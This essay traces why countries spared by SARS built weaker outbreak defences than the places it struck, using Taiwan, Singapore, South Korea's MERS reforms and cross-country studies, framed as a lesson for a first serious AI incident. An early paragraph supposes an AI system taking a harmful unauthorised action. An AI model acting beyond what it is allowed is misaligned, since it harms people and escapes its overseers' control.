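# Why countries spared by SARS did not learn from East Asia's experience, and what this suggests about a first serious AI incident

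## SARS, the countries it missed, and what learning from others requires

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a coronavirus disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002. It reached 29 countries and territories and killed 774 people before the last known chain of infection ended in July 2003. All but eight of the deaths were in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. The Asian places on that list then rebuilt their defences against new diseases. Most Western governments, which had seen a few imported cases, had not built the same defences when a closely related coronavirus reached them in 2020 and caused COVID-19.

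A first serious AI incident (an event in which an AI system causes harm, or takes a harmful unauthorised action outside a test) could well hit a single country or industry. Everyone else would then be in roughly the position of Britain, France and the United States in the summer of 2003, when they could learn from SARS mainly by studying what had happened elsewhere.

### The outbreak and where it landed

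The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. More than a third of the early patients handled, killed or cooked food animals for a living. The World Health Organization (WHO) received its first official report of the outbreak on 11 February 2003, which listed 305 cases of an unexplained pneumonia and five deaths. A WHO team did not get permission to visit the province until 2 April, according to WHO's *Consensus document on the epidemiology of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

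By then the virus had spread beyond Guangdong. An infected doctor from the province had spent the night of 21 February on the ninth floor of the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong, and at least 16 guests and visitors to that floor caught the disease. One of them started the Hong Kong outbreak, and others flew to Toronto, Vietnam and Singapore and started outbreaks there, according to the 2 July issue of WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*. The disease then spread mainly through hospitals. Health workers made up about a fifth of all cases worldwide and more than half of those in Vietnam.

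The final figures for the main places, from WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015), are these:

| | Probable cases | Deaths | Imported cases | First patient fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Struck** | | | | |
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | not applicable | 16 November 2002 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | not applicable | 15 February 2003 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 21 | 25 February |
| Canada (mostly Toronto) | 251 | 43 | 5 | 23 February |
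| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 8 | 25 February |
| Vietnam | 63 | 5 | 1 | 23 February |
| **Spared** | | | | |
| United States | 27 | 0 | 27 | 24 February |
| Germany | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 March |
| France | 7 | 1 | 7 | 21 March |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 March |
| South Korea | 3 | 0 | 3 | 25 April |

Japan does not appear in WHO's list. The six struck places had 7,980 of the 8,096 probable cases worldwide.

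"Struck" here means that SARS spread locally and kept spreading; "spared" means that it did not, even if a few travellers brought it in. The Philippines and Mongolia, with a little local spread each, fit neither group neatly. Other researchers draw the line elsewhere, which affects how to read their findings. *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) treats any country with a SARS case as having experienced the disease, which groups Britain, with four patients, with Hong Kong, with 1,755. The paper also includes a stricter comparison that counts only places with SARS deaths, but this still includes France.

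The case counts are less certain than they look. Taiwan removed 325 cases from its count after July 2003, 135 of them because laboratory information was missing or incomplete, and 101 of those 135 patients had died. Taiwan's count may therefore be too low, while the spared countries' counts are probably too high. When experts met in Geneva in May 2003, only 6 of the 64 probable cases in the United States had laboratory evidence of the virus, so some of the few patients who might have given Western governments experience of SARS may never have had it.

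WHO said at the time that SARS took hold in Toronto, and not in London or New York, because of when the first cases arrived. It had issued a global alert on 12 March and a stronger one three days later. According to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) of 18 June, the places with cases before the alert fared worst, because hospital staff did not know they were facing a new disease and took no precautions. Places that imported cases afterwards stopped the spread or held it to very small numbers, with Taiwan the notable exception.

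That account is plausible but incomplete. The first American patient fell ill one day after the first Canadian one, and the first British patient on 1 March, well before the alert (some may have fallen ill abroad and arrived later). The number of arrivals doesn't explain much either, since the United States took in 27 cases without any onward spread, while a single imported case in Vietnam led to 62 more. A good deal seems to have depended on which patients went to which hospitals. In Singapore, five patients accounted for 103 of the outbreak's 206 cases. A country that received a few infected travellers, none of them a heavy spreader, could avoid an outbreak without its defences being seriously tested.

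The alert does show that learning at a distance can work. Within days, doctors in Europe and North America changed how they handled feverish travellers because of what had happened to colleagues in Hanoi and Hong Kong. How much of that the spared countries kept after the emergency is a separate question.

### Why isolation was enough

SARS had no vaccine and no effective treatment. Health workers stopped it by old methods, finding and isolating the sick and tracing and quarantining their contacts. Whether such methods can succeed depends on two quantities. The first is the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when this number stays below one. In a population with no immunity and no precautions, it is called R₀, and the experts at the Geneva meeting put it at about 3 for SARS.

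The second quantity is the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, called it θ and showed that it matters as much as R₀. Suppose that hospitals manage to remove a fraction ε of the infectiousness that patients have once they feel ill. Each case then infects, on average,

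R = R₀ × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

other people. If isolation is immediate and perfect (ε = 1), this reduces to R₀ × θ, so isolation alone can end an outbreak only if θ is smaller than 1/R₀. In plain words, each person must infect fewer than one other before falling ill.

For SARS the threshold was about a third, and Fraser and colleagues estimated θ at under 11%. With those values in the formula, isolation had to remove up to three quarters of the infectiousness of sick patients. That was demanding, but hospitals could do it without new technology. The same researchers estimated θ at 30 to 50% for pandemic influenza.

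The clinical evidence also suggested that doctors usually had several days to isolate patients before they infected many others. Patients shed the most virus around the tenth day of illness, and in Singapore, patients isolated within five days of falling ill infected few others. There were exceptions, such as one of two index patients in Europe, who was infectious within a day or two of the first symptoms.

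They still had to use those days, and Toronto's hospitals relaxed their precautions too early. SARS then came back through patients whom nobody had recognised as having it. Of 74 cases reported between 15 April and 9 June, 67 resulted directly from exposure in one hospital. WHO stressed in June 2003 that the worldwide decline came from the work of governments and health staff, not from any weakening of the virus.

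Isolating people with symptoms was not enough to contain SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) estimates that R₀ was 2.19 and that 53% of transmission was presymptomatic. Even if everyone with symptoms were isolated perfectly and instantly, each case would still infect about 1.16 others (2.19 × 0.53), so the outbreak would keep growing. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, give the large share of infections from people without symptoms as a key reason this virus still circulates while SARS does not. To contain it, a country needed to find and quarantine large numbers of contacts quickly, before they felt ill.

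### A second chance: MERS

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, gave the countries spared by SARS a second chance to learn. Doctors first identified it in Saudi Arabia in June 2012, after the virus had passed from camels to people. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, gives a total of 2,519 cases and 866 deaths, about one death for every three cases. As with SARS, there was time to isolate patients, because concentrations of the MERS virus peaked in the second week of illness, according to the review *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*. Britain had five cases and three deaths. In May 2015 a traveller brought the infection home to South Korea from the Middle East, and a major outbreak followed in hospitals and clinics. Since South Korea was spared by SARS in 2003 but struck by MERS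 in 2015, its conduct before and after the 2015 outbreak can be compared within one country.

### Two kinds of learning and six steps

Direct learning means changing what one does because of one's own experience, and vicarious learning means changing it because of someone else's. Under either definition, a health ministry whose officials read everything about Singapore's outbreak and agreed with all of it, but changed nothing, would not have learned.

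Six things have to happen for one country to learn from another. The breakdown is this reference's own, not an established model. The six are easiest to see by following one finding from 2003, that SARS patients isolated within five days infect few others, to a government that had no outbreak.

1. Disclosure: the struck place makes its experience public. Singapore shared its figures on isolation and onward infection, and WHO published them.
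2. Judgement of relevance: officials in the spared place decide that it could happen to them. A chief medical officer reads the Singapore figures and concludes that a hospital at home would have done no better.
3. Recording: someone writes the lesson into a document that will outlast the people who remember the event. The national plan gains a page on isolating patients and tracing contacts for a new coronavirus.
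4. Assignment to an owner: a named body gets the duty, with money and staff. One public health office becomes responsible for having enough tracers and isolation rooms.
5. Upkeep: the owner keeps the capacity alive through years without a case. New tracers replace those who retire, and somebody checks the expiry dates on the masks.
6. Use: when an unfamiliar pneumonia appears, people take the plan out and act on it while the numbers are still small.

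Only the first step depends on the place that was struck. It can fail, as it did in Guangdong, where almost three months passed between the first illnesses and the first official report to WHO. The other five steps depend on the country that is watching, and a failure at any of them is enough to lose the lesson. A late failure is hard to see from outside, because a government that recorded the lesson and then stopped still has a document to show. Governments also don't always follow the steps in order. An office may exist before anyone writes the plan, and a change of government can send a settled lesson back to the second step.

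Following the steps also doesn't guarantee that the lesson is a good one. WHO suggested in June 2003 that the single most important tool against SARS might be the thermometer. This was sensible for a disease that spreads mainly from people with a fever. But if a spared government had copied it by putting fever checks in every airport and office, and had done nothing else, it would have missed about half of COVID-19's infectiousness. Tracing teams, laboratories and isolation rooms carry over from one disease to the next much better than any particular checkpoint does.

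### The question

What could a spared government have known, written, built and practised by December 2019?

The date was chosen because a cluster of unexplained pneumonia was detected in the Chinese city of Wuhan late that month. It guards against hindsight, because nobody can fault a ministry for lacking a test for a virus no one had yet found. The four verbs call for different kinds of evidence. Plans and risk assessments show what a government wrote, its laboratories, laws, staff and stockpiles show what it built, and the records of its exercises show what it practised.

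It is fairly clear that the countries SARS spared had access to what others had learned. WHO issued its consensus document on SARS on 17 October 2003, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO finds no evidence of airborne spread of SARS* (2003). The Geneva meeting behind it had a British chairman, Angus Nicoll of the Health Protection Agency, then the body responsible for infectious disease in England. In 2006 he and colleagues published a paper on the agency's lessons from SARS. The SARS Expert Committee's *Chronology*, part of Hong Kong's official inquiry, set out in English, day by day, what doctors had learned about the disease. American legislators had a briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, which suggested that the lessons of the outbreak could help with future ones.

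The largest unavoidable unknown was how much the next virus would spread before symptoms appeared. But Fraser and colleagues had explained in 2004 how to measure this by tracing contacts from the first cases onward and counting how many caught the disease from someone who was not yet ill. They urged making this a priority in any outbreak of a new disease. A government could follow that advice in January 2020 only if it already employed trained contact tracers.

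## What the struck places built after SARS and MERS

Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore began rebuilding their outbreak preparations soon after their last SARS patients recovered. Many of the changes were administrative: a chain of command, a duty to report, a place to put patients, and a budget for masks even in years when they weren't needed. South Korea made comparable changes only after MERS killed 38 people there in 2015.

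### Taiwan

Taiwan already had a disease control agency and a modern disease control law when SARS arrived, but they proved inadequate. Both dated from 1999, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster*. *How the lessons of previous epidemics helped successful countries fight covid-19*, a March 2021 set of short accounts by local experts, reports that central and local government had not coordinated their containment work and that some hospitals were unprepared. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* also describes a loophole in which some infected travellers concealed where they had been to escape quarantine.

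After SARS, Taiwan's government reorganised its disease control agency, hired infection control specialists, and assigned a team of 30 physicians to watch for emerging diseases. It amended its 1999 communicable disease law so that a Central Epidemic Command Center could direct ministries, private organisations and supplies in an emergency. From 2004, every airport had infrared scanners to detect passengers with fevers.

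Taiwan's officials used all this early. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, they began health checks on board flights from Wuhan. From 5 January they tested travellers for 26 viruses if they had a fever or cough and had recently been in Wuhan, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. The command centre opened on 20 January, one day before Taiwan found its first case. It banned the export of protective equipment and increased domestic production. In early February the government began rationing masks by name through pharmacies.

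On 7 February Taiwan also barred foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and began requiring its own residents returning from the mainland to quarantine at home for 14 days, as *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* recounts. Unlike the fever scanners, the quarantine rule did not depend on symptoms, so it suited the new virus better. By the end of November 2020 Taiwan had recorded 679 cases and seven deaths.

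### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's main reform was to put its scattered health protection work under one agency, the Centre for Health Protection, which opened in 2004. The government also adopted a tiered command structure for future outbreaks and spent heavily on research. When COVID-19 came, the government imposed increasingly strict border controls and quarantined arrivals and local patients.

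Gabriel Leung of the University of Hong Kong, who wrote the city's entry in the collection by Chua and colleagues, gives the public much of the credit. He argues that a series of outbreaks, above all SARS, had made people willing to follow health measures and even demand them. He finds this especially remarkable because the unrest of 2019 had left very little trust in the government. If he is right, habits such as mask-wearing did not depend on official authority.

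During the SARS outbreak, Singapore lacked suitable places to treat patients and used holiday resorts for quarantine. It then introduced colour-coded alert levels that told the public what to do at each stage, ran outbreak exercises in hospitals, and kept up to six months' supply of protective equipment and essential medicines. In 2006 it gave doctors an online portal for reporting infectious diseases. Its National Centre for Infectious Diseases, with 330 beds and its own laboratories, opened only in 2019, sixteen years after the outbreak that prompted it. Singapore kept funding the centre through successive budgets, although a project with no visible use for that long is easy to cancel.

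Singapore also kept using what it had built. The government set up a task force of several ministries for SARS, and again for pandemic influenza in 2009, Zika in 2016 and COVID-19. In 2020 it reactivated a network of private clinics, first used in 2009, to treat patients with respiratory symptoms at a subsidised price. Tracers quarantined the close contacts of each case, as they had in 2003. But some of the best-known tools were improvised during the pandemic, including phone-based tracing and the law enforcing social distancing, which legislators passed only in April 2020.

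### South Korea between SARS and MERS

South Korea's government acted before the country had any SARS patients. It sent quarantine guidelines nationwide on 12 February 2003, a day after China's first official report, and issued an alert on 16 March. According to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases* (Lee and Jung, 2019), WHO later regarded the country as a model of SARS prevention. But *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* lists SARS among the outbreaks that Korea handled poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that SARS never spread locally there.

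South Korea made some lasting changes. In 2007 the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) gained a division for public health crises, after WHO had urged countries to plan for pandemics in response to SARS. By 2009 the country also had a pandemic plan, and that year it rewrote its infectious disease law, partly in response to WHO's 2005 revision of the international health rules.

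On 4 May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from the Gulf, and a week later he fell ill with MERS. *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2015) used an interview with him and his records to establish that he had visited four medical facilities and come into contact with 742 people by the time he reached the National Medical Center on 20 May. He infected 28 people, and another patient infected 85. Five patients infected 153 of the 186 people who caught the disease, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022). In all, the authorities quarantined 16,693 people.

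Nearly all of this happened in hospitals. Patients made up 44% of the cases, family members and visitors 38%, and medical staff 17%, according to *The Spatial Allocation of Hospitals With Negative Pressure Isolation Rooms in Korea*. The share of family members and visitors was large partly because relatives in Korea often do some of the nursing. Patients also shared crowded emergency rooms.

The official response made the outbreak worse. Park (2017), in *Infectious disease-related laws*, notes that the health ministry still had not put MERS on its list of legally defined infectious diseases three years after doctors first identified it. State auditors found that investigators started late and stopped too early, without considering that the first patient might have infected others inside the hospital. Command passed from KCDC to the health ministry, then to the public safety ministry, and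 finally to the president's office. At first the government did not disclose which hospitals had MERS patients, so people kept going to those hospitals without knowing the risk.

### Whether South Korea had failed to learn from SARS

Twelve years after WHO described how SARS had spread through hospitals, an outbreak could still spread through South Korean hospitals in the same way, even though South Korea is close to several places that SARS had struck.

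The most likely explanation is that Korean officials learned the part of the lesson that matched their own experience. In 2003 they had kept SARS out with alerts and quarantine stations. Nothing in Korea that year showed how an undiagnosed patient could spread disease in a shared emergency room. Lee and Jung complain that prevention and response had not noticeably changed since SARS. This overlooks the new office and the new law, but it seems true of the hospitals.

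Chance makes the Korean case less clear-cut, as it does with SARS. With a different first patient, Korea might have avoided a large MERS outbreak in 2015 and kept its good reputation, even with the same hospitals.

Even so, the Korean case counts against the idea that East Asian countries were ready for COVID-19 because of their location or culture. South Korea had the same location and culture in 2015 as in 2020, but different laws, laboratories and recent memories.

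### What changed in South Korea after 2015

South Korea's National Assembly set up a special committee in July 2015, held nine hearings and asked for a state audit. The government then expanded the powers of the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) and created emergency operations centres staffed around the clock by full-time epidemiologists. According to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, legislators required officials to publish patients' movements, allowed them to compel testing, and provided paid leave for people in isolation. By 22 February 2020 the country had 1,077 hospital beds in negative-pressure rooms, where lower air pressure keeps contaminated air from flowing out.

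The reform that mattered most in early 2020 was emergency approval of tests, an idea South Korea took from the United States. Congress had created such a power in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, to let doctors use unlicensed drugs, vaccines and other products in an emergency. At a round table in July 2015, as the MERS outbreak was winding down, Korean medical specialists urged their government to adopt something similar. The government added two clauses to its medical device regulations and first used them in August 2016, for Zika and MERS tests. So South Korea did learn from another country's disaster, but only after its own outbreak had shown why it needed such a power.

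KCDC had also formed a standing group with private laboratory experts. In December 2019 it led a tabletop exercise in which a Korean family came home from China with a mysterious pneumonia. *Preventing the Next Pandemic*, a King's College London report from spring 2020 by Pacheco Pardo, Avendano Pabon and colleagues, calls this exercise a very useful template for what followed.

Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, describe how testing expanded in each outbreak. All three work for the Korean disease agency, so they are judging their own employer, but the dates they give allow a comparison:

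| | MERS, 2015 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First case confirmed | 20 May | 20 January |
| Local government laboratories join | 30 May | soon after 24 January |
| Private laboratories and hospitals join | 3 to 6 June | 7 February |
| Days from first case to private testing | 14 to 17 | 18 |
| Test materials | sold for research only | approved for emergency use |
| State of the outbreak when private testing began | new cases about to fall or already falling | 11 days before the Daegu outbreak came to light |

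Private laboratories joined the testing effort slightly later in the 2020 outbreak than in the 2015 one. But in 2015 they had to find out in the middle of the outbreak which research products they could safely use, while in 2020 KCDC decided to bring them in when the country had four patients. On 28 January it invited manufacturers to apply for approval, and the next day it published its own testing method. The first approval came on 4 February, and three days later 47 medical institutions had completed training, passed a proficiency test and begun work. Daily testing capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000.

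On 18 February the 31st case led investigators to a church in Daegu, and testing of about 9,000 of its members began two days later. South Korea was lucky that the large outbreak came after the laboratories were ready, but they were ready because KCDC had begun preparing them early.

Much of the speed came from practice. The same steps that took about 60 days for Zika in 2016 took ten days for COVID-19, because the procedures already existed and the new test worked on the same principle. Park, Kim and Lee add that the steps would have taken much longer if the country had needed to import its test materials.

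The law alone was not enough to get people tested quickly. The United States issued its first emergency approval for a COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, the same day as South Korea. By 25 February it had tested 425 people, while South Korea had tested more than 35,000. Kim attributes the gap to the American system being designed to hand out drugs and vaccines after an attack, while the Korean one was designed to find infected people. That is plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of a law's purpose from their other differences, including Korea's rehearsal with Zika.

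South Korea's hospitals were less ready than its laboratories. Daegu had 59 patients on 21 February, but only 15 could get a bed because there were too few negative-pressure rooms. *Crucial role of temporary airborne infection isolation rooms* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reports that some critically ill people died without hospital care. Korean experts also criticised the reforms because the specialised infectious disease hospitals did not exist yet and KCDC still answered to the health ministry, according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*.

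### What a spared place could copy

Pacheco Pardo and colleagues argue that other wealthy countries could copy East Asia's institutions much more easily than its culture or political systems. This is clearly right for laws, since South Korea copied American rules. Laboratories and stockpiles cost money, but a country can build them without having lived through an outbreak.

Equipment alone guarantees little, though. Taiwan already had 764 negative-pressure rooms when SARS struck, and the disease still spread through its hospitals. Taiwan lacked coordination, which takes practice even when it is required by law.

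Public habits are harder to transfer. A ministry can stockpile masks more easily than it can get people to wear them without being asked. These habits also did not come only from outbreaks. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* notes that Koreans also wore masks against air pollution and seasonal dust, and partly as fashion.

Experienced officials are scarce everywhere, and even struck places lose them. A doctor who was 45 during SARS was over 60 when COVID-19 arrived. According to the King's College report, agencies kept their knowledge as people left by holding regular exercises, training staff, and revising plans after outbreaks abroad, such as Ebola. Taiwan's yearly influenza vaccination campaign kept health officials and private providers used to working together. Spared countries could have done all of this. The report also lists a specialised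 agency and a written plan as ways to preserve knowledge, but Britain and the United States had those too.

### Wuhan and the limits of reform

Mainland China also rewrote its rules extensively after SARS. Early in the outbreak, news of a detected case had taken eight or nine days to reach the authorities. The central government issued regulations on health emergencies in May 2003 and on reporting in November, and a general emergency law followed in 2007. Doctors eventually had to report any officially listed disease online within two hours of diagnosing it, and the law punished concealment.

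China notified WHO faster under the new system. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*, count 87 days from when the first known SARS patient fell ill to when China notified WHO, compared with 26 days for COVID-19. Their review draws heavily on official documents and mostly praises the government, though they acknowledge an initial delay.

That delay began in Wuhan, where the local government at first did not tell the central government what doctors had found, according to Pacheco Pardo and colleagues, citing the Financial Times. They blame a general reluctance to send bad news upwards and a fear of harming the local economy. Mandatory reporting of COVID-19 began only on 20 January, when the government listed the disease, 43 days after the first known patient fell ill. Wuhan began isolating confirmed and suspected cases the same day. China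 had put the lessons of SARS into law and given officials a duty to act on them, but it still lost time because the people responsible for raising the alarm had reasons not to.

Hong Kong failed later and in a different way. Its defences kept deaths low in 2020 and 2021, but in early 2022 the Omicron variant spread despite them and killed thousands of people within a few months, most of them old and unvaccinated. SARS had ended without a vaccine, so in 2003 the city gained experience with masks, isolation and hospital precautions, but learned little about how to persuade people in their eighties to get vaccinated. Two years with few infections may also have made vaccination seem less urgent. The favourable assessments from the King's College report and from Leung date from 2020 and early 2021, when the main task was still to keep the virus out.

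## Whether exposure to SARS made the difference

Most of the six places that SARS struck did well against COVID-19 in 2020. What they learned in 2003 may have helped, but five of the six are in East or Southeast Asia and have other things in common that might also have helped. Several groups of researchers have compared many countries to try to separate the effect of SARS from other factors. Their evidence is fairly good on whether people paid attention sooner, weaker on whether governments acted sooner, and contradictory on deaths.

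### Attention in January 2020

Ru and colleagues started with Google searches made between 20 and 31 January 2020. On 20 January a well-known Chinese epidemiologist confirmed on national television that the new virus was passing between people, and three days later the government locked down Wuhan. The study covers 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China. Only 25 of them had a confirmed case by the end of the month, so for most of them the outbreak was still abroad.

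Google scores a search term from 0 to 100 according to its share of all searches in a place. The score for "SARS" was 5.8 points higher in the 28 places that had recorded a SARS case in 2003 than in the 150 that had not. It was 14.4 points higher in the 10 places that had recorded a SARS death than in the rest. Both figures allow for income, population, trade with China and the few early COVID-19 cases.

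The 2020 working paper describes these gaps as search levels two and five times as high. It calculates those multiples by dividing each gap by 2.6, the average score of the whole sample. Comparing the groups directly would give larger ratios, roughly four and nine for an otherwise average place. But three quarters of all places scored 1 or less, so no multiple is very informative here.

The results for "coronavirus" are more useful, because someone who looks up SARS may only be remembering it. After adjusting for differences between continents, the score was 13.5 points higher in places with SARS cases and 19.3 points higher in places with SARS deaths, against an average of 9.2.

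Investors in countries that had suffered from SARS seem to have noticed sooner too. The Economics Observatory's *What do we learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* summarises a study of share prices, also led by Ru. Markets in those countries reacted to the Wuhan outbreak in late January, while markets elsewhere began to tumble only in late February, after severe outbreaks in South Korea and Italy.

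Besides memory of SARS, air travel is another possible reason for the difference. Travellers carried SARS to well-connected countries in 2003, and most of those countries were still well connected in 2020. The study controls for trade with China but not for air travel, so some of the extra searching may have come from people who expected the new virus to arrive through the same airports.

### How fast governments acted

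Governments seem to respond to public attention. Aksoy, Ganslmeier and Poutvaara (2020), in *Public Attention and Policy Responses to COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that attention depended strongly on whether a country had cases of its own. They also found that governments were more likely to impose restrictions where attention was high, even after allowing for the number of cases and deaths. So most of the world began to pay attention once the virus had arrived, though people in some places may have done so a few weeks earlier because of their experience of SARS.

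Ru and colleagues tested whether governments with SARS experience acted sooner, using the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database of what each government did and when. For 142 countries between 1 January and 10 May 2020, they looked at restrictions on schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, domestic movement and international travel. They counted a restriction only in its strictest form, such as closing schools at every level.

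Their method, a duration analysis, follows each country from its first confirmed case until the day a restriction takes effect. It estimates how likely a government that has not yet acted is to act that day, and how this changes as cases rise. Leaving out the control variables, the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp[β₁ ln(1 + C) + β₂ S ln(1 + C) + β₃ S]

Here h(t) is the rate at which governments adopt the restriction on day t, h₀(t) is a baseline rate, C is the number of cases so far, and S is 1 for a country that recorded a SARS death and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of interest is β₂, which is positive if governments with SARS experience responded more strongly to each rise in cases.

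For all six restrictions, the response to rising cases was stronger in countries that had SARS deaths. Each time cases grew about 2.7-fold, the rate at which countries closed all schools rose by a factor of 1.8 in those without SARS deaths and 3.8 in those with them. For workplaces, the factors were 1.4 and 3.8. The working paper also reports these results as percentages, such as 195% for workplaces, but it calculates them by dividing two factors that should be multiplied, so the percentages are best ignored.

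A government could respond more strongly to rising cases without responding earlier. For example, it could be slow at ten cases and very quick at a thousand. Which group acts first also depends on β₃, which is not in the working paper's tables.

The six restrictions are also a poor summary of what the places hit by SARS did. Taiwan began health checks on flights from Wuhan three weeks before its first case, but the analysis starts with the first case. A government that kept its outbreak small by tracing contacts might never need to close every workplace, and in these data it would appear to have failed to act. The study may well therefore understate how quickly the places hit by SARS moved. The St. Louis Fed's *Learning from Experience* (2020) concludes that countries affected by SARS also appear to have been quicker with tests, which the six restrictions leave out.

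When Ru and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in 2021, they kept the findings on searches and restrictions in the abstract and added that people in countries with SARS experience complied more with distancing rules. The abstract no longer included the working paper's claim that these countries had fewer infections and deaths. That claim was based on a simple comparison of averages from March to May 2020, without adjusting for other differences.

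### Which places count as exposed

All of these results depend on what counts as experience of SARS, and a threshold of one case is very low. *Factors Influencing Asia-Pacific Countries’ Success Level in Curbing COVID-19* lists New Zealand among the countries with experience of at least two earlier outbreaks, although the country had only one SARS patient.

Counting only places with SARS deaths is more sensible, but the ten that remain had outbreaks of very different sizes. SARS spread widely in five of them: Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. France, Malaysia, the Philippines, South Africa and Thailand had one or two deaths each. South Korea is not in the group because it had no SARS deaths, and the outbreak that changed its defences was MERS.

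The weakness is clearest in the test that leaves out Asia. Ru and colleagues ran it to check whether closeness to China, or something else Asian countries share, explained their results. The results held up. Among 136 countries outside Asia, searches for "SARS" were 14.5 points higher in those where people had died of SARS, and the governments of those countries responded more strongly to rising cases on all six restrictions.

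But only Canada, France and South Africa recorded SARS deaths outside Asia, and France and South Africa had one each. The memory of a single death in 2003 seems unlikely to have shaped French policy 17 years later. With only three exposed countries, the usual margins of error are also unreliable. The estimate for schools looks implausible because it implies that each 2.7-fold rise in cases had an extra elevenfold effect in countries with SARS deaths.

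Ru and colleagues argue that SARS deaths had a stronger effect than SARS cases. Outside Asia, though, the gap in searches for "coronavirus" was slightly larger when they measured SARS exposure by cases (17.3 points) than by deaths (15.3). That difference is well within the margin of error, but it doesn't support their argument. The results outside Asia may reflect how wealthy and well connected the countries were more than their exposure to SARS.

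### Whether it saved lives

Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, did find an advantage for countries with SARS experience. They compared up to 99 countries in each week from late January to the end of 2020, using 21 pre-pandemic characteristics, and averaged the weekly results. They measured SARS experience by the number of SARS cases, so Hong Kong scores much higher than Britain. A country one standard deviation higher on this measure had roughly 30 to 40% fewer COVID-19 deaths a week.

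In the first seven weeks, however, countries with SARS experience had more COVID-19 cases. Chang and colleagues suggest that this was because of China. China may also have influenced the results for the rest of the year, since it had by far the most SARS cases and reported few COVID-19 cases after its first outbreak. The study also found that happier countries did worse and religiously diverse ones did better, which suggests that a few of its 21 associations may be accidental. The researchers describe their results as correlations.

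Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19 mortality impact?* They took another team's figures for the years of life each of 80 countries had lost to COVID-19 by 6 January 2021. They looked for combinations of five conditions that went with high or low losses: a slow response, earlier epidemics, an old population, a dense population and a high income.

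No single condition was necessary for low or high losses. Japan, Latvia and Croatia had low losses without experience of earlier epidemics. Britain, Spain and Sweden had that experience and still had high losses. A regression linked such experience to higher losses.

Chen and colleagues counted a country as experienced if it had been through any one of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola, and 58% of their sample qualified. Britain did so with a handful of imported cases. The study is good evidence that a few cases give no protection, but we can learn little from it about the effect of a real outbreak. Their more helpful finding is that a quick response worked well whatever a country's income or past experience.

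The death counts are another difficulty. Chen and colleagues give Bolivia seven years of life lost per 100,000 people, one of the lowest figures in the world. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which adjusts for unreported deaths, puts Bolivia among the countries with more than four deaths per 1,000 people. Its count runs nine months longer, but most of the gap probably comes from deaths missing from the official figures.

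What a country learned from an earlier epidemic may matter as much as whether it had one. Fox, Kim and Standley (2023), in *HIV policy legacies, pandemic preparedness and policy effort to address COVID-19*, compared countries' HIV policies with their response to COVID-19. Countries whose laws protected people with HIV, and did not criminalise groups at high risk, were slower to impose closures at first, though this difference faded. They also gave more economic support, and continued to do so. The slower closures make sense because public health workers had firmly rejected quarantine for HIV, which spreads through intimate contact. Unlike countries that had learned from SARS to isolate people early, those with long experience of HIV had learned to avoid coercion.

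### Other explanations

Being close to China may explain why people in Taiwan and Vietnam were watching Wuhan in January. It is a poor explanation for their low death tolls, because it also meant the virus could reach them early and leave them little time to prepare. Thailand, for example, confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January.

Geography also helped. Chang and colleagues found more cases in countries with more foreign visitors, mainly in the first half of 2020. Islands can control who enters more easily, but their governments still have to decide to close the border in time. Taiwan, Japan, Australia and New Zealand are all islands. Britain is also an island, but it lost more than 1,000 years of life per 100,000 people by early January 2021, while Japan and New Zealand each lost fewer than 10. Norway and Vietnam did well despite long land borders.

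Bollyky and colleagues tested whether countries with stronger health systems and better-prepared governments fared better in the pandemic. They compared 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as age, altitude, season and income. Neither of the two main international scores of pandemic preparedness had any meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Measures of health care had none either, although Chang and colleagues found fewer deaths in countries with more hospital beds. Preparedness scores mostly record which plans and capacities a country has, and a country can have them without using them well.

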